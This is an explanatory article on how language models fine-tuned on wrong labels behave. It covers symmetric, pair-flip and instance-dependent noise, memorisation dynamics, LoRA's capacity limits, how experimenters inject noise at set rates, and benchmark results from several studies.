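# Fine-tuning language models on wrong labels: the methods and how they are tested at set noise rates

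## What label noise is and why models learn it

Label noise means wrong target outputs in a machine-learning model's training data. The term comes from classification, where each training example has a label such as "spam" or "not spam". For language models, the term also covers wrong written answers, such as an incorrect sum or a reply that names the wrong drug.

The usual setting for language models is supervised fine-tuning. A developer takes a model pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, then trains it further on a much smaller set of examples for one task. Each example pairs an input with the output the model should give. The procedure doesn't check these outputs, so training makes a wrong output more likely in the same way as a correct one.

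A training target can be a class label or a free-text answer. A class label comes from a short fixed list, so it is either right or wrong. A free-text answer can be correct except for one figure, or differ from the reference answer and still be correct. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes experiments that corrupted both kinds of target. The experimenters flipped the sentiment labels of reviews, swapped answers to questions for other answers from the training data, and replaced translations with unrelated sentences. The last two changes usually produce answers that are entirely wrong, which is cruder than most mistakes people make.

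### Where wrong labels come from

Expert labelling is expensive, so developers instead pay crowd workers, write heuristic rules (such as marking any word on a list of first names as a person), scrape text and labels from the web, or ask another language model to label the data. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method NoiseAL, names web crawling and crowdsourcing as common origins of noisy datasets.

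*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) directly compares sources of label noise for one task, finding and classifying the names in news text. For 5,885 sentences, it compares several existing or newly made sets of labels with a carefully corrected version.

| Source of the labels | Noise share | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | Right name, wrong type (74% of errors) |
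| Crowd workers, by majority vote | 36.6% | Missed names (62%) |
| Automatic matching against knowledge bases | 31.3% | Missed names (65%) |
| Heuristic rules and similar weak sources | 40.4% | Wrong type (36%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | Other words marked as names (45%) |

The noise share here is 100 minus an F1 score, which counts both missed and spurious names, so it is not quite the fraction of wrong labels. The crowd figure also depends heavily on how one combines the workers' votes. If a perfect judge had picked the right label whenever at least one worker gave it, the share would have been 15.3%. The GPT-3.5 figure comes from an old model that had a single example in its prompt and was poorly suited to the task.

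### Noise rates and kinds of noise

The noise rate is the fraction of training examples whose label is wrong. At a rate of 30%, the wrong labels can be spread over many classes or all be the same class. A transition matrix records this difference. It has a row for each true class and a column for each observed label, and each entry gives the probability that an example of that class gets that label. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the matrix to distinguish the main kinds of noise.

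Under symmetric noise, a flipped label is equally likely to become any other class. For news articles labeled sports, business, politics or science, at a noise rate of 30%, the sports row of the matrix has 70% for sports and 10% for each other topic.

Under asymmetric noise, the new label depends on the true class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) gives the example of annotators who mistake trucks for automobiles in low-resolution pictures. Researchers often imitate this with pair-flip, which moves every flipped label to the next class on the list. The sports row might then be 70% sports and 30% business.

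Instance-dependent noise varies between examples, even within a class. For example, a report on a football club's stock-market listing is much more likely to be mislabeled as business than a match report is, though both are sports articles. No single matrix can describe this, so *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) writes the matrix as T(x), a separate table for each input x. The 2020 survey describes such noise as more realistic but says few methods had dealt with it because it is hard to model. Free-text answers don't fit neatly into any of these matrices because they have no fixed set of classes.

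### How cross-entropy treats a contradicted label

Fine-tuning usually minimizes cross-entropy, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the target. If the model gives the target label probability p, the loss is −log p, which is near zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. For a written answer of n tokens, the loss is −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gives the i-th target token, given the input and the target tokens before it.

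Training lowers this loss by adjusting the model's logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, give the size of the push on the target's logit as 1 − p. Suppose a news classifier is 97% sure that an article is about sports and gives each other topic 1%.

| Label on the article | Probability the model gives it | Loss | Push on its logit |
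|---|---|---|---|
| Sports (right) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Business (wrong) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The wrong label produces a gradient 33 times as large as the right label does, and it lowers the sports logit by 0.97 in the same step.

This design makes sense because a low probability often marks something the model has yet to learn. But Wang and colleagues point out that the loss treats a gap in the model's knowledge and a faulty target alike. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the term "confident conflicts" for tokens where the model strongly favours one continuation and the target is another. When they excluded from the loss the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens), the usual decline in the model's general abilities nearly disappeared.

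Such a conflict can also occur when the label is correct. The maths data in that work consisted of correctly answered problems, and one illustration is a target that calls a ball a "truncated icosahedron". A hard push is a sign that the model and the target disagree, and either may be wrong.

### The common pattern first, the wrong labels later

Wrong labels usually don't dominate training at first, even though they have a strong effect on the model. The news example can show why. Under symmetric noise at 30%, 70 of 100 sports articles are labelled sports, and 10 carry each of the other three labels. For simplicity, we assume that the model at first cannot tell one sports article from another.

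1. At the start the model gives every topic 0.25, and every example has a loss of 1.39. The 70 clean examples each push the sports logit up by 0.75 and the 30 wrong ones each push it down by 0.25, for a net push of 45 upwards. Each other topic gets a net push of 15 downwards. The clean labels agree with one another and the wrong ones scatter.
2. The pushes balance when the model gives sports 0.70 and each other topic 0.10. Its top prediction is now right for all 100 articles, including the 30 with wrong labels. The loss has fallen to 0.36 on the clean examples and risen to 2.30 on the wrong ones.
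3. From here the model can lower its loss only by telling the 30 apart from the 70, through a player's name or an odd turn of phrase. This is memorisation: fitting a particular example's label without learning a rule that carries over to new cases. As it proceeds, both losses head for zero and the gap between them closes.

With asymmetric noise, the gap in the second step is smaller. If all 30 wrong labels are "business", the model settles at a probability of 0.30 for "business", and the loss on the wrong examples is only 1.20.

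Real networks behave much like this in many experiments. *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces the idea to two older findings, that deep networks can fit an entire dataset of random labels and that they learn simple patterns before memorising. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that both stages occur even in a simple linear classifier. Early on, the correct labels set the average direction of training because they are the majority. As the model fits the correctly labelled examples, their gradients shrink, while the gradients from wrong labels grow and come to dominate. The same team trained an image classifier with 40% of labels flipped at random, and it predicted the true class for many mislabelled pictures before it memorised the wrong one.

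Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, a small pre-trained language model, to find names in text with up to half the labels corrupted. They describe a fitting phase, then a plateau of several epochs (passes through the data) in which BERT did not learn the corrupted labels, and then a phase in which it memorised them. The plateau did not appear when they started from random weights, so pre-training seems to cause it. Sorting examples into two clusters by loss alone identified the mislabelled ones with an F1 score above 90%. Yuan and colleagues plotted BERT's losses on a question-classification dataset with 40% asymmetric noise and found that the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples were also separate early in training but later converged.

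*Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) gives perhaps the clearest view of the switch from learning a rule to memorising wrong labels. The team trained a small language model from scratch on four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct first digit of the sum (5, from 5485) on nearly all the mislabelled problems, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000 it began to reproduce the wrong answers. Even then, the correct digit could often be read from its middle layers, and accuracy on new sums stayed near perfect. So a model can memorise wrong answers without losing the rule it has learned, at least at a noise rate of 5%. The team expects generalisation to collapse eventually as the rate rises.

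Models sometimes fit wrong labels before correct ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock) and found that the networks fitted the wrong labels first, by a modest margin. They used full-batch training, where every update uses the whole dataset, and saw the same order in a small network for handwritten digits. They attribute this order to each wrong label having a larger effect on the training updates.

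Merdjanovska and colleagues found a more practical exception. In their tests, models fitted simulated noise only after the familiar delay, but began fitting the real errors of people and automatic labellers from the first epochs. They suggest that real errors have patterns of their own. If annotators file every story about football finances under business, for example, that mistake is itself a common pattern, and the arithmetic above gives no reason to expect models to be slow to learn it.

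### LoRA and the room to memorise

Memorisation takes capacity, and many fine-tuning runs are set up to use little of it. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs fewer resources than updating the whole model. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. For a 768-by-768 matrix, LoRA at rank 4 trains 6,144 values, compared with 589,824 in full fine-tuning.

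Steele (2026), in *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise*, argues that this limit protects against wrong labels. A rank-r correction has r(d + k − r) degrees of freedom, and when there are more examples than that, it cannot fit some assignments of labels. The proof does not show that the wrong labels in any given dataset are among them. In Steele's experiments on news topics, adapters of rank 2 and 4 could not fit all the labels at higher noise rates, while those of rank 32 and 64 came close even at 40% noise. With rank 8 and 30% noise, the loss fell first on clean examples and later on mislabeled ones. These tests used a small model and only symmetric noise.

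The limited capacity that protects such methods from wrong labels also hindered learning from clean examples in earlier work by Kim and colleagues, cited in *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025). The protection may also be weaker than it sounds for ordinary projects. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, LoRA could match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and an adapter that can learn everything useful in a dataset can probably learn many of its errors too. LoRA fell behind when the data exceeded its capacity, and even on small datasets it could fall behind with large batches or when the experimenters adapted only the attention layers (the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another).

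### Four responses

Developers who suspect wrong labels can change the loss so that a target to which the model assigns a very low probability has less effect on training. They can keep only some of the examples, usually those with a low loss early in training. They can also relabel suspect examples, using the model's own early predictions or a larger language model. Many methods combine two or more of these approaches.

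The remaining option is to collect better data, which can help more than noise-robust methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged results over the clean version of their training set and six noisy ones. Plain fine-tuning reached an F1 score of 77.2, the best of six noise-robust methods reached 78.4, and plain fine-tuning followed by further training on a small set of clean examples reached 82.7.

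## Injecting noise at 30, 50 and 70 percent

To test whether a method copes with wrong labels, experimenters usually take a dataset with good labels and deliberately make some of them wrong. They then know which labels are wrong and what the right ones were. With naturally noisy data, someone would have to check every example by hand to learn that.

*RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that has a language model find and rewrite suspect answers in its own fine-tuning data, at noise rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. It also tests NoiseAL at these rates for comparison. Yuan and colleagues, who developed NoiseAL, had tested it with synthetic noise only at 20% and 40%.

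### The steps in order

1. Start from trusted labels and keep a copy of them.
2. Choose the type of noise and the rate.
3. Fix the seed of the random number generator, so that the same labels flip each time and every method trains on the same corrupted data.
4. Flip labels in the training set.
5. Compare the result with the copy to get the realised rate, and count how many labels went from each class to each other class.
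6. Leave the test set clean.

The first step is harder than it looks because standard benchmarks already contain errors. Yuan and colleagues give an error rate of 3.9% for the test labels of IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. If the training labels are equally bad, flipping 5% of them at random leaves about 8.5% wrong. At higher rates the existing errors add less to the total, partly because some flips correct labels that were already wrong, so flipping 40% leaves 40.8% wrong.

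A seed makes an experiment repeatable but ties the result to one draw of the noise. Yuan and colleagues averaged over five seeds, but they don't make clear whether each seed redrew the noise or only changed the training run. When comparing several rates, it helps to give each example one random number between 0 and 1 and flip every label whose number is below the rate. Every label that is wrong at 30% is then also wrong at 50% and 70%, so any change in the score comes from the added errors.

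The test set has to stay clean because a perfect model would score only 30% on a test set with 70% noise, while a model that had learned the errors could score higher. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* used the same clean test set for every noise condition for a given model and task.

Experimenters differ more in how they treat the development set, the separate examples they use to choose settings and decide which epoch's model to keep. Yuan and colleagues used a clean one for both NoiseAL and its rivals. This is fair to each method but probably raises all their scores, because a clean development set helps experimenters stop training before the model memorises wrong labels. The effect can be large. In *DivideMix* (2020), an image classifier trained with plain cross-entropy on ten classes at a nominal 50% symmetric noise reached 79.4% test accuracy in its best epoch but averaged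 57.9% over the last ten epochs.

Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test in *AlleNoise*, a dataset of misfiled products from an online shop. They corrupted the validation data as well as the training data and reported the final model's score, whatever it was. This is closer to the situation of a developer who has only noisy labels. A developer with 500 trusted examples, the size of Yuan and colleagues' development set for question classification, could also train on them.

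### Two flip rules

Let K be the number of classes and ε the noise rate. Under symmetric noise, an example of class i gets its label as follows:

- it keeps label i with probability 1 − ε;
- it gets each other label with probability ε/(K − 1).

In code this takes two random draws, one to decide whether the label flips and one to choose among the K − 1 other classes.

Under pair-flip noise there is only one place for a flipped label to go:

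- it keeps label i with probability 1 − ε;
- it gets label i + 1 with probability ε, and the last class wraps round to the first.

With two classes, symmetric and asymmetric noise follow the same rule. Yuan and colleagues list them separately for IMDB, where plain fine-tuning of BERT at a 40% noise rate scored 64.9% with symmetric noise and 63.8% with asymmetric noise. Under their formulas these are two runs of the same experiment, so the 1.1-point gap roughly indicates how much such scores vary by chance.

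Their printed formula for asymmetric noise has a mistake. It assigns probability 1 − ε to the true label and ε to each other label, so each row of the transition matrix adds up to 1 + (K − 2)ε, which equals 1 only when K, the number of classes, is 2. For Trec, a set of questions in six classes, each row adds up to 1.8 at a noise rate of 20%. Rescaling the rows to add up to 1 would make 56% of the labels wrong.

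The mistake doesn't seem to have affected the data. Yuan and colleagues also ran an older method, SelfMix, on Trec with 20% asymmetric noise and report how many labels were correct in each of the two groups it produced. Together, the groups contain 4,384 correct labels out of 5,452, so the actual noise rate was 19.6%. The formula probably should have assigned ε to a single other class, as pair-flip does. This fits their main text, which describes flipping each label to "the corresponding class".

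### What the three rates do to 1,000 questions

In a set of 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions where the right answer is always A, symmetric noise at 30% changes 300 labels, about 100 each to B, C and D. The table gives the same calculation for the other rates and for questions with fewer options.

| Options | 30% noise | 50% noise | 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 700 right, 100 for each wrong option | 500 right, 167 each | 300 right, 233 each |
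| Three | 700 right, 150 each | 500 right, 250 each | 300 right, 350 each |
| Two | 700 right, 300 wrong | 500 right, 500 wrong | 300 right, 700 wrong |

At 70% noise with four options, most labels are wrong, but the right answer is still the most common label, so a model that picks the answer that best fits the data should in principle still get it right. With three options, the right answer is no longer the most common label at 70% noise. With two options, the labels are no better than chance at 50% noise, and at 70% they train the model to pick the wrong answer.

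The tipping point follows from the flip rule. The true class is the most common label as long as

1 − ε > ε/(K − 1).

Multiplying both sides by K − 1 gives K − 1 − (K − 1)ε > ε, and therefore

ε < (K − 1)/K.

The limit is 50% for two classes, 66.7% for three, 75% for four and 83.3% for the six classes of Trec. Under pair-flip noise, all the wrong labels go to one class, so the correct label is the more common one only if 1 − ε > ε, and the limit is 50% however many classes there are. At 70% pair-flip, the 1,000 questions would have 300 labels for A and 700 for B. Similarly, *DivideMix* stops at 40% for asymmetric noise because some classes become impossible to tell apart above 50%. Yuan and colleagues reach the same two limits in a proof about the noise rates that certain loss functions can tolerate.

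These limits matter for the noise rates in *RobustFT*. Two of its five datasets, MMLU and ARC, contain exam-style questions, nearly all with four options. PubMedQA has three answers (yes, no and maybe), and FPB, a set of financial news sentences, has three labels (positive, neutral and negative). If the noise was symmetric and every flipped label was wrong, 70% is below the limit for MMLU and ARC but above it for PubMedQA and FPB.

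The task can still be hard below the limit. If a class has only 20 examples, 70% symmetric noise with four classes leaves about 6 correct labels and 4.7 of each wrong label, so a wrong label will often outnumber the correct one by chance.

Noise can exceed 50% and still have some of the structure of asymmetric noise. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification* (2020) mixes asymmetric and symmetric noise in this way for images in 100 classes. One mixture sends 20% of labels to a particular wrong class and scatters another 50% over all the wrong classes, so the true class keeps 30% and its nearest rival gets about 20.5%. Plain training reached 32.9% accuracy on this mixture and 38.0% on one with only 50% noise in total, of which 40 points went to one wrong class. The extra 20 points of noise lowered accuracy by only about five points because much more of the noise was scattered.

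### Borrowing mistakes from an LSTM

Neither flip rule looks at the text of an example. For instance-dependent noise, Yuan and colleagues took their errors from a weak classifier instead. Their printed algorithm has four steps:

1. Train an LSTM, a small recurrent neural network, on the clean data.
2. Record the class it predicts for each training example.
3. Pick at random an example that the LSTM got wrong, and make the LSTM's prediction its new label.
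4. Repeat until the number of changes reaches the noise rate times the number of examples.

The resulting errors are more plausible than random ones, because each is a mistake that a classifier really made on that text.

An LSTM that classifies 850 of 1,000 articles correctly makes only 150 mistakes, but a noise rate of 30% requires 300 wrong labels. The printed loop also never removes an example after picking it, so if run as written, it would reach 300 by picking some articles more than once and would change at most 150 labels.

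Yuan and colleagues' main text describes a slightly different rule, in which the new label is the most probable class among the *other* classes. An article that the LSTM classified correctly can then be given the second most probable class, so any noise rate is possible. But a two-class dataset such as IMDB has only one other class, so flipping a random sample of examples produces ordinary symmetric noise. Plain fine-tuning on IMDB reached 74.7% with 40% instance-dependent noise, about ten points more than with 40% symmetric noise, which suggests that the two kinds of noise were not the same. Either the team flipped mainly the reviews that the LSTM got wrong, or fewer than 40% of the labels were changed. A published count of the changed labels would show which explanation is right.

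These tests leave out Trec because it is small and its classes are very uneven. At a high noise rate, a rare class could end up with more wrong labels than right ones.

A simpler method flips labels according to which classes a classifier tends to confuse. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification* calls this "nearest noise" and bases the flip probabilities on the confusions of an image network with 53% accuracy. Labels therefore flip more often between similar classes than dissimilar ones, but within a class, an ambiguous picture is no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one.

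### The rate requested and the rate obtained

Experimenters also define symmetric noise differently. The main experiments in *DivideMix* replace the labels on a share of the training data with random draws from all the classes, including the true one, so some labels stay the same. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification* sets out both definitions. Each wrong class has probability ε/(K − 1) if the draw excludes the true class, and ε/K if the draw includes it. In the second case, the realised noise rate is only ε(K − 1)/K.

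| Nominal rate, true label allowed | Realised, four options | Realised, three options | Realised, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| 70% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.0% |

The actual noise rate is only slightly below the nominal rate when there are many classes. With 100 classes, a nominal 50% becomes 49.5%. Language tasks often have only a few possible answers, and the gap can then be large enough to make a severe test moderate.

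Including the true class in the draw also changes what the highest rates mean, because no nominal rate can then make the true class less common than the others. Even at a nominal 100%, when every label is random, each class gets an equal share and the realised rate is (K − 1)/K. This is the same limit as before, and it falls there because the label contains no information about the true class at that rate.

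A smaller difference comes from how the code chooses which labels to flip. Some code flips each label independently with a set probability. For 1,000 examples at 30%, the number of flips has a standard deviation of about 14, so the realised rate will usually be between 27% and 33%. With 100 examples, it could easily be 22% or 38%. With the 112,400 training articles of AGNews, a news-topic dataset, it would rarely be more than 0.3 percentage points off. Other code picks exactly 300 of the 1,000 examples. This fixes the overall rate, but the rate within each class can still vary unless the code also fixes the count for each class.

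The labels in Yuan and colleagues' Trec data seem to have been flipped independently, each with a 20% probability. Flipping exactly 20% of them would have changed 1,090 labels, and 1,068 were changed. The standard deviation for independent flips is about 30, so a gap of 22 is unremarkable.

All of this is easy to check by comparing the two sets of labels. *BadLabel* (2023) generated ten noisy sets with different seeds for each type of noise, counted how often each true class was changed to each other class, and combined the counts into an empirical transition matrix. Pooling seeds is a good test of whether the code follows the intended rule. For a particular training run, a matrix computed from the one noisy set the model saw is more useful.

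### Making a written answer wrong

For written answers, the experimenter has to decide what a wrong answer should look like.

The easiest way to create a wrong answer is to take a random one from the training pool, as *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* did for its questions. This requires no other model, and the answer has the right style and roughly the right length. But it is often the wrong kind of answer, such as a date in reply to "who", which may make it unrealistically easy to detect with a method that filters out bad data.

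An answer swapped in from another example can also happen to be correct. If a share sᵢ of the pool has answer i, the probability that a random swap returns the original answer is s₁² + s₂² + …, summed over all distinct answers. In a pool with 60% "yes" and 40% "no", that is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%, so swapping 30% of the answers would make only 14.4% of all answers wrong. These matches are much rarer among names and dates, but common answers such as "two" still cause some.

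Another option is to ask a language model for a wrong answer. This can produce the kind of mistake a person might make, such as one slip in an otherwise sound calculation. But the model may still give a correct answer, or just reword the original one. If people wrote the clean answers, the wrong ones may also share a recognisable machine style, and a detector could learn that style rather than the errors.

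A third option is to edit the correct answer, for example by changing one number or name, so that the experimenter knows exactly where the error is. However, the noise rate is the share of examples that contain an error, while the loss is a sum over tokens. If 30% of the answers contain one wrong token out of 100, only 0.3% of the training tokens are wrong. Replacing those answers completely would also give a nominal noise rate of 30%, but a far larger share of the tokens would be wrong.

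However the wrong answers are made, experimenters need to check each one against the question. Comparing strings is not enough, because "0.5" and "1/2" are the same answer and a question may have several good answers. A program can check arithmetic. Longer answers need a person or a second model, and it makes sense for a person to recheck a sample of the model's results. Skipping this step lowers the realised noise rate without anyone noticing, and in reinforcement learning some maths answers that researchers had assumed were wrong turned out to be right.

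### The missing rule in RobustFT

Luo and colleagues report splitting each dataset into training and test parts and introducing noise into the training part at 30%, 50% and 70%. They do not state how they made the noise. A single rule for changing class labels cannot have covered all five datasets, because many answers in DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, are numbers or phrases from a passage.

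The flip rule is also unclear from the README in luo-junyu's *RobustFT* repository. It lists a data folder for each dataset and scripts for cleaning, converting and evaluating the data. The cleaning script takes the noise rate as an option, but no listed script creates the noise. For 1,000 four-option questions at a nominal 70%, the possible rules would give very different numbers of wrong labels.

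| Possible rule | Right labels left | Labels for the most common wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, true label excluded | 300 | 233 |
| Symmetric, true label allowed | 475 | 175 |
| Pair-flip | 300 | 700 |

The right answer is only slightly ahead under the first rule and well ahead under the second, while the third consistently trains the model toward a wrong answer. If a language model wrote the wrong answers, they would probably cluster on the most plausible wrong option for each question, which would be a fourth pattern. Comparing the noisy training files with the original answers would show which rule Luo and colleagues used.

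## What happens when nothing is done about the noise

A remedy for label noise is only worth using if it beats plain fine-tuning, which is ordinary supervised training on the noisy data. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (April 2026) measures how much performance plain fine-tuning loses to noise. The three models tested are old and small by current standards: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B (about 500 million) and Llama-2-7B (7 billion). The experimenters fine-tuned each one on 10,000 Yelp reviews, 10,000 questions about short passages and 20,000 English sentences with French translations. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the targets and tested each model on 1,000 clean examples per task.

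| Task | Model | Untouched | Clean labels | 20% noise | 30% noise | 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions (word overlap, F1) | GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
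| Translation (BLEU) | GPT-2 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| | Qwen2 | 18.3 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 16.6 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

At 20% noise, no score fell by more than about seven points. At 40%, the models lost 21% of their clean score on average, or 16% if GPT-2's translation result is excluded. GPT-2's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell by 64%, but its clean score was only 5.1.

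Models fine-tuned on noisy data outscored their original versions in 26 of the 27 cases. The exception is Qwen2 on sentiment, which scored 70.0% before fine-tuning and 57.7% after fine-tuning with 40% noise. The near-zero sentiment scores of GPT-2 and Llama-2 before fine-tuning probably reflect the format of their answers more than their ability, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected label.

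The experimenters also put errors in the input while leaving the labels correct. They misspelled about 10% of the words in an affected text ("fodo" for "food") or broke the grammar ("the food were terrible"). Of the 54 resulting scores, 53 were within three points of the clean score, and many were slightly above it. The comparison with label noise is uneven, because a flipped label is entirely wrong while a review with a few typos is still readable. Still, the results suggest that a developer with limited time should check the labels before the spelling.

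Wrong labels mostly changed the later layers, which hold most of the information about the task. CKA, a measure of similarity between models, is 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way relative to one another. Two models trained on clean labels with different random seeds scored at least 0.89, while a clean model and a noisy one scored between 0.11 and 0.42. The early layers stayed similar in most cases, and attention patterns changed little. The clean and noisy models had different internal representations of test examples even when they gave the same prediction.

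### How far to trust a single run

Some of these results are hard to explain as effects of the noise rate. Llama-2 scored 52.2 on questions at 30% noise and 73.9 at 40%. GPT-2's score on questions rose from 35.5 to 44.0 when 40% of the inputs had typos, after barely changing at 20% and 30%.

The likely reason is variation between runs. The experimenters repeated the Llama-2 sentiment test at 40% noise with three more seeds and got accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Including the original run's 85.1%, the four accuracies have a standard deviation of about 31 points. Even the average of five such runs would have a standard error of about 14 points.

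The run at 27.2% is well below chance for a two-class task. Either the model learned to give the opposite label, or it often gave neither label, as Llama-2 without fine-tuning apparently does. The experimenters think 40% noise puts this model near a critical threshold, where the random seed determines whether training succeeds or collapses.

A remedy tested only once, on Llama-2's question answering at 30% noise, could have looked 20 points better than plain fine-tuning just because the plain run went badly. When runs can collapse like this, publishing every score is more informative than publishing an average.

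According to an appendix, the experimenters got GPT-2's 75.5% on sentiment at 40% noise by flipping labels they had selected for their influence on the model. When they flipped random labels instead, GPT-2 scored 82.3%. Their main description of the noise doesn't mention this selection, so it is unclear whether the scores for Qwen2 and Llama-2 also depend on it. If they do, the table overstates the harm from random errors.

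### Does LoRA protect against wrong labels?

Qwen2 and Llama-2 lost accuracy even when fine-tuned with LoRA, which is supposed to reduce memorisation. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *Towards Robust and Generalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Noisy Label Learning*. They trained BERT for 20 epochs, with rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices of each attention layer. They reported both peak accuracy and average accuracy over the last few epochs.

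| Data and noise | Full, peak | LoRA, peak | Full, late | LoRA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 (five-level sentiment), 40% symmetric | 50.6 | 50.2 | 42.9 | 47.5 |
| BANKING77 (77 kinds of bank query), 40% symmetric | 84.3 | 86.8 | 72.6 | 85.8 |
| Trec, 60% symmetric | 90.2 | 89.4 | 55.9 | 77.2 |
| SST-5, 60% instance-dependent | 44.8 | 44.2 | 38.9 | 39.8 |

The peaks with and without LoRA are close, so LoRA helps little if training stops at the right moment. If training continues past that point, LoRA helps a lot under symmetric noise but adds less than a point under instance-dependent noise.

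With 60% noise, adapters also fitted the correctly labelled examples much less well than they did when there was no noise. Kim and colleagues therefore designed CleaR, which tries to reserve the adapters for clean examples:

1. Train normally for a few epochs and record the loss on each example.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses, and use them to estimate the probability p that each label is correct.
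3. At each layer, switch the adapter on with probability γp, where γ is a cap of at most 1. Otherwise the example passes through the frozen weights alone.

With γ at 1, an example with p = 0.7 uses the adapters in 70% of layers on average. CleaR also penalises the model for departing from its earlier predictions. On BANKING77 with 60% symmetric noise, CleaR raised LoRA's peak from 81.9% to 84.2% and its late average from 77.5% to 83.5%.

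#### What the capacity bound covers

A rank-r correction BA to a d-by-k matrix cannot fit every assignment of labels to n training examples once n exceeds r(d + k − r), by Steele's bound. This limit is the number of entries in B and A, r(d + k), minus r² that are redundant because multiplying B by an invertible r-by-r matrix and A by its inverse leaves BA unchanged.

For one 768-by-768 matrix in BERT at rank 4, the limit is 4 × (768 + 768 − 4) = 6,128. Trec has only 5,452 training questions, and Kim and colleagues adapted 24 such matrices, so the limit doesn't rule out memorising all of Trec. Yet LoRA's accuracy late in training was 21 points higher than full fine-tuning's, which may be better explained by LoRA memorising more slowly. Its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 77.2%, which suggests that memorisation was already under way.

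Steele also derives how the best rank depends on the noise rate η. Generalisation error has three parts, which scale as r^(−2α) for patterns the adapter is too small to express, rd/n for chance variation in the sample, and ηrd/n for wrong labels. Here α describes how easily a low-rank correction can capture the task. The total is smallest when r is proportional to

(n / (d(1 + η)))^(1/(2α + 1)).

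So the best rank falls as noise rises, and Steele advises using a lower rank when noise is likely. But the formula implies only a small adjustment. With α between 1 and 2, the range Steele considers common, going from no noise to 40% noise lowers the best rank by 7% to 11%, or from 8 to a little over 7. In a sweep on AG News with 30% noise, the best rank was about 8, but a sweep at one noise rate can't show whether the best rank falls as noise rises.

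In Steele's main test, plain LoRA training reached 91.5% on AG News with 30% symmetric noise, and no remedy beat it by more than 0.2 points. LoRA may have little to do with this good score. Steele left a complete comparison with full fine-tuning to future work and used a learning rate of 0.00002, whereas Kim and colleagues tried 0.0001 to 0.0005 for their adapters. In Steele's theory, a lower learning rate delays memorisation.

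#### Why the April 2026 result differs

The April 2026 experiments include one direct comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning, with GPT-2 on sentiment at 40% noise. LoRA scored 73.9% and full fine-tuning scored 75.5%. With 1,000 test reviews, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the results show no clear difference.

The result is compatible with Kim and colleagues' findings, because the set-ups differ in ways that should affect LoRA's advantage. GPT-2 was trained on each review three times, while BERT was trained on each example 20 times. Most of LoRA's advantage appeared late in training, so a three-epoch run may be too short to show it. Flipping influential labels may also have harmed the model early in training, before a limit on memorisation could help.

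The capacity bound gives no reason to expect protection in the other April 2026 runs either. For sentiment, Qwen2-0.5B had rank-8 adapters. A single 896-by-896 matrix at that rank has 14,272 degrees of freedom, more than the 10,000 training reviews. Llama-2 had rank-32 adapters, and one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at that rank has about 261,000 degrees of freedom.

LoRA seems to help most when a developer trains for many epochs on data with scattered errors. It gives little protection against errors that a model learns in the first few passes.

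### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model memorises the wrong labels, usually by keeping the version that scores best on held-out data. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, compared this with training until the loss stopped falling. Their held-out data had noisy labels too.

| Data and symmetric noise | Trained to the end | Stopped early |
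|---|---|---|
| AG News, 40% | 84.5% | 92.4% |
| AG News, 60% | 61.6% | 89.5% |
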